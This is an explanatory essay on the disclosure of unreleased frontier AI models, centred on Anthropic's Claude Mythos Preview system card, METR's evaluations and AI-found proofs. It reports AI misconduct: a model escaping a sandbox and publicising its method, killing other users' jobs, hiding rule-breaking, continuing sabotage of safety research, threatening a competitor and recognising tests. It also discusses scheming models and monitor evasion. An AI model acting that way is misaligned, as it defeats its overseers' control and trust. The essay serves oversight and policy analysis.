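# What outsiders can learn about frontier AI models that are not released

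## Unreleased models and who wants to know about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, often use a new model internally for weeks or months before customers can use it, and some models never reach customers. An unreleased model is one that exists but is not generally available, though staff may already be using it. Outsiders learn about it from the developer, from someone the developer has given access, from an authority with the power to request information, or from a leak or an accident.

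Companies use these models for a good deal of work before anyone outside sees them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set March 2028 as the target for a "true automated AI researcher". If unreleased models are helping to build the ones outsiders will later use, then decisions made in private determine much of what is released, and when.

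### From training to general release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes two stages of training. GPT-4 first learned to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback to adjust the model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the weights are worth stealing from the day training ends.

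Staff then start to use the model in the developer's own work, such as coding, research or training other models. This is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper consider a system internally deployed, rather than in development, once it is performing tasks and producing value. The version that staff use may differ a lot from the one customers get later. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and they can let an internal model read the company's code or launch training runs. Customers get a model with refusal training and content filters, through an interface that limits and logs what they do.

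Some models then go into limited release, where only chosen partners have access. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff had been using since 24 February 2026. General release comes last, when anyone, or any paying customer, can use the model and in some cases download the weights.

The stages overlap. Staff go on using a model after its release, often in a variant the public never gets, and a company can keep retraining an internal model without ever calling a version finished, so people disagree about what "internal deployment" should cover. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for systems available only to the developer, as do Kwon and Casper. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object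 that this leaves out models that a company sells and also trusts with its training pipeline. They count any model that does such privileged work, released or not, and use "unreleased" for models available only to the developer. Their usage seems better, because a company's controls on a model that can edit training code matter just as much when customers also have a version of it.

### Why disclosure came to wait for release

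In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), contained benchmark scores, sample texts and a description of the training data. OpenAI held back the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use them to impersonate others and mass-produce fake news, spam and phishing messages. It released a much smaller version immediately, a medium one in May, one with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

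OpenAI had four partner research organisations study the full GPT-2 model before releasing it to the public. Their topics included how readily people believe machine-written disinformation and how terrorists might adapt the model, and OpenAI considered the results when deciding whether to release it. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish. By then OpenAI had also talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It released the full model with a model card, a short document on the model's known problems.

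Explaining a model when it is released treats release as the main source of danger. This made sense for GPT-2, because OpenAI was worried about what outsiders would do with it. The announcement doesn't discuss risks from OpenAI's own use of the model, and there was little reason to, since GPT-2 was so limited that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

GPT-4 fits the pattern less well. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). Before the release, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe early versions, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources (it probably could not). The system card compared an early version with the launch version and showed, for instance, that the early one posed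 a greater risk of helping to plan attacks, but readers got this comparison only once OpenAI was selling the safer version. The public could use GPT-4 but got a less complete account of it than the full one OpenAI had given of GPT-2, a model the public could not use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety, though OpenAI promised further technical details to some third parties.

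Lawmakers started from similar assumptions. Kwon and Casper trace the gaps in AI rules to product regulation, in which development ends before deployment begins, harm comes from customers' use, and legal duties begin when the product enters the market. Crash tests for cars work this way. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the standard in mid-2026 was still to assess a single model when it was publicly deployed. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk claims, would prefer periodic assessments of a whole company.

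### What outsiders find out by using a model

After a model is released, its developer is no longer the only source of evidence about it. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors, none of which depends on the company's cooperation. Within months of the release of GPT-2's smaller versions, one developer had put up a website where anyone could try them, another had built a code-completion tool, and researchers had published a method for detecting the machine-written text. Anyone who doubts a company's benchmark score for a released model can run the benchmark again, but for an unreleased model they have only the score the company published.

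This leaves regulators with a circular problem, because they need information to know where to look but can get it only through oversight. Kwon and Casper's example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate proposal. It would let officials request code, data and weights, but they would already have to know which company to ask, and purely internal systems give no outward signals. Testing the public version of a model, with its filters and narrow permissions, reveals little about what a helpful-only variant does with access to the company's servers.

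Some writers conclude that companies should release models sooner. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, argues that a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society unable to keep up, and that limited release to partners loses most of the benefit. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the model has been public for at least 90 days. He offers this as an amendment to Amodei's idea of a waiting period, which would not require release.

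A drawback of release is that everyone gets the model. The 2026 essay concedes that rivals could use it to speed up their own research, and that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short run. The delay could also help defenders. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes it as a buffer in which security firms could use an internal model to find and patch weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. Disclosure is a milder remedy than release because it gives outsiders information about the model without giving them access to it.

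### Dangers that do not wait for release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, set out the basic case. Testing before release makes sense for dangers that come from customers, but METR named three that do not. Thieves can steal the weights. Employees can misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model itself may pursue goals nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying its weights out of the company, possibly during training.

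METR also pointed out that the risk of theft is harder to end than the risks from customers' misuse or staff use. A company can end those by withdrawing the model from customers and stopping staff use, but it still has weights that could be stolen. A test just before release therefore comes too late for theft as well as for internal misuse.

Theft was the best publicly documented of the three at the time. AI Frontiers reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, and that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. It doesn't report that weights were stolen in either case. The xAI leak also gave outsiders a minimum count of one company's internal models, which they seldom have.

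METR then argued that if a company imposes risks on the public, the public deserves to know what the company is doing about them, and independent experts should check. It added that people need to know what is possible so that they can adjust. Its example was an image generator without safeguards. People who know that it can produce photorealistic pictures of anything will distrust pictures and be harder to fool.

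Apollo's primer followed in April 2025 and added concentration of power as a threat. Stix and colleagues suggested that a company might not sell access to its best system, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers might be worth more inside the company than on the market, and each release gives competitors a tool. Such a company could pull ahead of its rivals and eventually gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions, while outsiders judged it by its older public products. The other threat in the primer is that a company could unknowingly use a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues its own goals, to help build that system's successors.

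Much of this was conjecture, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge in the primer. They found no public evidence either way on whether companies applied weaker safeguards internally. They had only a few examples of long internal use, such as GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI and an Anthropic employee's remark that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. The evidence has grown since. By November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had told Mills about stronger models that their companies had not released, as reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026).

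The case for disclosure is stronger for some of the four dangers than for others. Concentration of power depends on outsiders not noticing, so even knowing that a much stronger model exists helps somewhat. Outsiders need more detail to judge misuse by staff and misbehaviour by the model, because they have to know about permissions and monitoring. Publicity may push a company to improve its security against theft, but it also helps thieves know where to look, and METR acknowledged that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection. METR compared responsible disclosure to the handling of a newly found software flaw, which the finder need not announce on the day of discovery.

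### What developers could report

METR and Apollo did not specify exactly what a company should put in such a report. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They suggest starting with four, one from each category, which they think would give outsiders a lot of information with little burden on the company.

| Kind of information | Question to ask first | What the answer would tell an outsider | What the developer risks |
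|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones? | Whether there has been a jump, for example in cyberattack skills | Rivals learn of its progress and speed up |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | How far an error or sabotage could spread into later models | Rivals learn its methods; thin oversight draws criticism |
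| Safety mitigations | What safeguards apply to the internal models? | Whether protection matches the danger | Attackers learn what to evade |
| Governance | Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond? | Whether it has a plan before something goes wrong | Weak procedures become visible |

The full list includes more probing items, such as how long models run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of the company's internal computing they use, and whether anyone has tried to make a model consistently fool its monitors. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They prefer a standalone report to a chapter in a system card (the report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that developers usually publish at release). A system card would miss internal work unrelated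 to the model being released.

Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has running at a time but set the question aside as less important. This omission is questionable, because readers who don't know the number cannot tell whether a report covers every deployment, and companies would have to list their deployments anyway to answer the other questions.

### The costs, and who should get the details

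The most obvious risk of disclosure is that it exposes trade secrets. Figures on computing power could reveal a new training run well before the model is released. A description of monitoring systems could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. Competitors who learn that a company has moved much of its computing to internal research might do the same, so a measure meant to reduce risk could speed up the race. Charnock and colleagues add a subtler risk, that a company required to publish what it finds about its own practices may examine them less closely.

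One proposal is to give the public summaries, and to give regulators and trusted outside evaluators the details under confidentiality agreements. A company could publish computing figures in normalised form, or name a model's family after a short delay. It could also describe how it trains a model to behave well with little risk, since such descriptions seldom reveal a specific weakness. It could share details of how its monitors work only with people who have agreed to keep them confidential. OpenAI has already published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, so some of this is feasible.

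The split addresses concerns about trade secrets and attackers fairly well. It does less about embarrassment, as Charnock and colleagues admit, because a regulator reading in confidence may still dislike what it reads. It also doesn't ensure that the reports are true, since a developer could understate its models' risks if nobody outside can check. Charnock and colleagues think the temptation is weak because published claims form a record that others can later hold against the company. But that deterrent works only if the facts eventually come out, and they may not if a model is never released. The reports' reliability therefore depends heavily on the trusted parties, and on whether they see the models and systems themselves or only the company's description of them.

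Readers need different information depending on the decision they have to make. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) takes this point from corporate sustainability reporting. Investors want to know about risks to the company's finances, and civil society groups want to know about effects on people. Benchmark results help AI researchers and customers but mean little to most investors or policymakers.

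The public needs to know roughly how far unreleased models are ahead of those on sale, what the company uses them for and what rules it has set itself. A summary of this is enough for people to prepare and to object. Evaluators check whether the summary is accurate, so they need the material it leaves out, such as test results, monitoring records and preferably the model itself. Government agencies need confidential notice of thefts, serious incidents and jumps in dangerous abilities while there is still time to act. Legislators can do without most of the technical detail, but to decide whether legal duties should begin at release or at first internal use, they need comparable figures from several companies on how long models stay internal and what they are used for during that time.

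## Claude Mythos Preview: a system card for a withheld model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The card is about 245 pages long, though almost nobody outside the company could use the model. It was Anthropic's first system card for a model it had decided not to sell to the general public, so it is a good test of how much a developer will choose to disclose about such a model.

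In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi called Claude Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 to start out with no public release. That claim can only cover announced models. Anthropic had a more specific worry than OpenAI did about GPT-2, and it published the system card without waiting for a full release.

### Six weeks of internal use

Early results in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as a version had done well enough on tests during training. This time Anthropic restricted the model to a small group for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team checked whether the model would try to steal its own weights, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how it handled a week's worth of real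 coding requests from staff. The team found no evidence that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and on 24 February Anthropic opened it to wide internal use.

Testing then showed that, without human help, the model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for withholding the model, since the skill could help attackers as well as defenders. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to partner organisations that maintain important software, which may use it only for cybersecurity work.

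Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required it to withhold the model. The company used its own judgement, and outsiders know why it withheld the model only because it chose to explain.

### Hacking skills and reckless shortcuts

Anthropic had previously measured hacking ability mainly with exercises in which a model breaks into deliberately flawed systems. It ran 35 such exercises from Cybench, a public collection, and Mythos Preview solved each one on all ten attempts, so Cybench is no longer very informative about the strongest models. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

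In a harder test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. The model had to turn one of them into a working attack on the browser's JavaScript engine, with several of Firefox's other defences absent. Nearly all of its successes relied on the same two bugs, but it still beat its predecessors when Anthropic removed those bugs and reran the test. Overall, Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could only unreliably exploit one.

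Alignment is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by almost every measure, but also thinks it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any so far. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Staff gave Mythos Preview wider permissions than earlier models and watched it less closely, so its rare failures did more damage.

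Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In a test, one version followed an instruction to break out of a sealed computer and message the researcher, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. Another ended every user's evaluation jobs when a researcher wanted to stop only one. In a few cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic believes the model was taking reckless shortcuts on its assigned tasks and had no hidden aim, and it found no clear cover-ups by the final version.

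The 24-hour review missed the worst of this behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them. It says that the review could not reproduce long working sessions well, that rare behaviour takes many sessions to find, and that a small test group could not provide the variety of ordinary use. This is probably the card's most useful admission for outsiders, because it gives them a reason to doubt a clean result from any short test before internal deployment, whoever runs it.

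The longer tests may also make the model look better behaved than it would be in actual use, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. By examining the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic thinks the rate is low enough for its overall picture to hold, but it had not applied the method to earlier models, so readers have nothing to compare the figure with.

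### METR's estimate of 16 hours

Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon at no less than 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Anthropic's section on outside testing mentions METR's work in one sentence and gives no figure.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks. It then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Mythos Preview's result therefore means it can be expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert 16 hours.

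A 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for 16 hours. In January, METR (2026) warned against reading horizons this way and noted that models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. It also stressed how imprecise the estimates are. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The central estimate for Mythos Preview is more than three times as high, but the two intervals overlap.

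METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours is a lower bound. Only five of its 228 tasks are longer than that, according to Tokenfeed, so METR had few tasks that could measure a model that strong. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview could do a lot of work that takes an expert more than a day, but it gives little indication of whether the true figure is nearer 16 hours or 50.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's own numbers to estimate Mythos Preview's time horizon, and concludes that it probably exceeds 40 hours. For three of its automated research tasks, Anthropic gives a score that it treats as equal to 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview reached that score on two of them. That conclusion seems too strong. Three tasks are very few, and Opus 4.6 had already passed the 40-hour mark on one of them, which involves speeding up a piece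 of code. With an experimental set of supporting tools, Opus 4.6 sped the code up 427-fold, more than the 399-fold that Anthropic reports for Mythos Preview.

### Did people or AI produce the gains?

The card's most consequential claim is about how Anthropic built the model, because it bears on whether AI systems are already speeding up the development of their successors. Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold for this, roughly the point at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

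The doubt arose because Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. To measure this, the company combines results from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into a single score for each model and plots the scores of its best models over time. The line became steeper with Mythos Preview. The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Few benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, so its score is quite uncertain.

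Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal sensitive research.

Outsiders can test some of the surrounding argument. The models that might have helped develop Mythos Preview belonged to an earlier generation, and anyone who has used the public versions can form a view of how much original research they could do. Anthropic also points out that a rise in capability up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, so it cannot show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute. That reasoning is sound and can be checked without inside knowledge, but it is less reassuring than it appears,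 because it means that the effect of Mythos Preview on its successors was still unknown when the card came out.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI, and the average answer was about four times. It argues that overall progress rises much less, because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. It estimates that the model less than doubles progress, and that a doubling would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger than staff reported.

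Anthropic doesn't give the formula, but a reader can estimate what it implies. Suppose progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to a fixed power, *e*. If a 40-fold rise in output doubles progress, then 40^*e* = 2 and *e* is about 0.19. A fourfold rise then multiplies progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. If *e* were 0.5, the same survey answers would imply a doubling. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on an exponent that outsiders can't examine, applied to staff members' impressions of their own productivity.

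The company's other evidence is mostly informal. Its automated research tasks no longer help, since recent models beat the best human results on them. In a survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it didn't do so. It relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked.

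Anthropic published partly redacted examples of the model's failures to illustrate that judgement. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments after optimising some code, mostly rerunning identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. These examples make it believable that the model was a poor substitute for a senior researcher. But they do not show where the gains came from, and a model could speed up research a good deal without replacing anyone.

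Staff had also claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made several major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic investigated, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or different in kind. The company acknowledges a selection bias, since it followed up only the claims that favoured the model. People can also underestimate how much an AI system helped them, and researchers have an obvious incentive to do so when describing their own advances.

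The claim about human research seems plausible, but readers have to take it on trust. Anthropic says that it gave external reviewers more detail and refers readers to its section on outside testing. That section covers tests of the model but doesn't identify who reviewed the origin of the gains or report what they concluded. Publishing a reviewer's name and a one-sentence verdict would have made the claim considerably stronger without giving away the research.

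### Old versions, chosen testers and no duty to publish

The system card was very detailed, but Anthropic published it six weeks after staff began using the model. The most serious incidents involved earlier versions, which some outside pilot users had also worked with and which Anthropic had since replaced. The public therefore learned of the danger only after Anthropic believed it had largely fixed the problem. The card could not help anyone who needed to act during those six weeks, such as an official worried about a model escaping its restrictions.

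The system card also describes the model at a single point in time. Its results are for the final version unless Anthropic states otherwise, but most of the outside tests, including METR's and those described below, used earlier versions.

| Who ran the test | What they studied | Version | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed partners | Attacks on simulated computer networks | Early | First model to complete one of their private networks, a task of over 10 hours for an expert; failed on a simulated industrial system |
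| Unnamed partners | AI research | Early | Found 4 of 5 key insights in an unpublished task, against 2 for Opus 4.6 |
| Unnamed partners | Sabotage of AI safety research | Two unreleased versions | Never began sabotage unprompted; continued sabotage already under way in 12% of cases, then 7% in the later version, against 3% for Opus 4.6 |
| Andon Labs, a testing company | Running a simulated vending business against rivals | Earlier | Much more aggressive than Opus 4.6; threatened to cut off a competitor's supplies |

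Several of these results are unflattering, so Anthropic evidently did not filter out all the bad news. It also let most of the partners decide what to examine within a broad area. But it chose the partners and supplied the model versions, and readers get most of the findings in Anthropic's summary, often without knowing who made them. The testers behind the table's figures on AI research were severely short of time, so those figures probably understate what the model could do. Anthropic says it regrets that it couldn't give Andon Labs the final version.

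Cybench, CyberGym and Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated behavioural tests, are public, but readers can't use them to fill these gaps without access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reasonably keeps its fuller set of internal test scenarios secret, because future models could learn to recognise the tests if descriptions of them got into the training data. The Glasswing partners have the model, but their terms of use restrict them to cybersecurity work, so they are poorly placed to check claims about sabotage or research.

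Outsiders also could not count on a card being published at all. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion when it *releases* a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. The card is inconsistent on whether Mythos Preview was released. A footnote describes it as unreleased, while the cybersecurity chapter calls it the most capable model for cybersecurity that Anthropic has released. A model that never left the company would presumably not trigger this rule, although Anthropic intends its periodic risk reports to cover all its models. The policy is voluntary, and the reports on internal use required by California and New York law go to the state.

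### How other developers describe internal use

The card is detailed, but it covers only one company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has asked several companies the same questions about internal use. Five companies answered the survey for its winter 2025 index, which rated eight companies and was announced that December in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

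The companies' practices differed widely. OpenAI said that outside safety tests finished after broad internal deployment. One company completed them beforehand, and another did so for a few abilities, including cyberattack skills and scheming. One company had no formal risk management requirements for safety testing before internal use, while another put in the same effort as for external release. OpenAI said its public framework calls for extra safeguards during development once a model reaches or seems likely to reach the "Critical" level of capability. It said it had no such model.

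The institute also asked which safeguards apply to internal models. One company reported keeping records of all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and two reported restricting helpful-only models to staff with a research need. OpenAI referred to its previous answer, so the survey doesn't show whether it kept such records. Another company said only that its approach was rigorous and nuanced and depended on the case.

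Asking every company the same questions lets readers compare them, which a single system card does not. But the Future of Life Institute had to rely on the companies' own descriptions and cannot make them reply. Only five of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition completed the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

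In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. This resembles Anthropic's distinction between speeding up individual researchers and speeding up the whole field. Google's conclusion is firmer than the one Anthropic had reached about Mythos Preview six months earlier, but each company was judging its own internal evidence.

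Google's disclosure also followed the usual timetable. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". A second post by Kavukcuoglu made it generally available on 13 October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to safety the same day, so people could try the model almost as soon as they could read about its risks. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement or release date how long Google's staff had already been using it.

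### Restricted and public versions of the same model

Anthropic has since moved closer to that timetable by pairing its restricted models with public ones. It launched Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners alongside Claude Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards, and published a long system card. But *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the models' size, architecture, training data or training methods. Anthropic then published a joint card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reported their cybersecurity results together and referred readers to its August 2026 risk report for more on the company's uncertainty.

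The current pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, are the same underlying model and share a system card. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, while Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. This is an improvement for outsiders, who can now test much of what Anthropic claims about the restricted model by using the public one. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, for example, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

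Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, is least useful for checking the abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, but gives no score for Fable 5.2. Running the same test on Fable would measure its safeguards as well as its skill, so only Anthropic and the organisations it has vetted can check the 76.3% score.

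## The Riemann hypothesis proof and other announcements about unreleased models

Anyone can check a mathematical proof without using the model that found it, whereas readers of a system card have to trust the developer's measurements. Between May and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced three major results in mathematics and one in cryptography. At least three of the four involved models that the public could not use. The results are good evidence of what these models can do, but the announcements contain very little information about the models.

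### Four results and the models behind them

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in a plane. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the solution disproved this. OpenAI credited "an internal OpenAI model", and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* adds that the model was not available to the public. OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the result and published their reactions, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Access to the result let the mathematicians judge the argument but not the system that produced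 it.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In a statement quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he worked with "Claude", a name that covers all of Anthropic's main models. The mathematicians who checked the proof don't identify a version either, so readers can't tell whether he used a released or an unreleased model, or which of Anthropic's system cards applies, if any.

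On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace conjecture. The conjecture, open for decades, says that every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved rule for moving the points of a space with lengths and angles) keeps some smaller closed part of the space within itself, but Anthropic's operator does not. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic credited an internal Claude research model, and that the company's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

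Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both posted a joint statement saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models".

| Result | Description of the model | Safety information | What outsiders did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, 20 May | An internal OpenAI model | No system card that readers could match to an unnamed model | The model's name, and access to it |
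| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Claude, version not given | No system card with the proof | The version, and a readable proof |
| Invariant subspace, 2 December | An internal Claude research model | No system card with the paper and proof | The version, and access to the model |
| Cryptography, 5 December | Unreleased models | A short explanation of why the companies test for this skill | The models' names, the algorithms affected, the methods and the exact dates |

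The missing names also make the announcements hard to use later. If OpenAI or Anthropic releases one of these models under a product name, outsiders will not be able to connect its system card to the earlier result unless the company discloses the link.

### What a checked proof establishes

Alpöge released his proof without a paper, only as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step against fixed logical rules, and the check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the argument.

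A valid Lean file can still prove the wrong theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred AI-written mathematical papers at once. About 38 of the 290 machine-checked files among them (roughly 13%) did not state the theorem their paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). OpenAI also withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a sign error.

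*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers ruled out this kind of mistake in the Riemann proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The volunteers ran these last checks on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. They did not need to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude, and their certificate doesn't mention Claude.

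Go Check Yourself took similar care with the invariant subspace result, rebuilding the proof without running Anthropic's scripts and passing it through three checkers. It also removed the word "closed" from the statement, making it false, and confirmed that the proof then failed. Two preprints from 2023 had reached the opposite conclusion about Hilbert spaces, and the checked proof shows that both are wrong.

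Both proofs are therefore sound, and each sets a lower limit on ability because a model produced it at least once, with whatever help it had. This is useful information for outsiders, who had expected such a result to take much longer. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone, including an AI, would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Mowshowitz found that the projected date for a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was still around 2035.

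Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. He has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, which reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not yet prove. So mathematicians could be certain that the result is true while still working out why.

### Attempts, cost and human help

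A proof contains no record of the failed attempts that came before it. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *N* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If it tries 5,000 times, it has about a 99.3% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^5,000). A model that succeeds half the time has almost the same chance, 99.2%, after seven attempts. Either model could produce the same proof, so outsiders who see only the proof cannot tell which model produced it. If each attempt cost $1,000, a success would cost an average of $1 million with the first model and $2,000 with the second.

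Real attempts are less independent than this because copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so extra attempts help less than the formula suggests. But the same arithmetic applies when a company tries many different problems and announces only those it solves. An earlier Anthropic post is an exception, though readers learned of a failure only because a success came with it. Anthropic had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but along the way it raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

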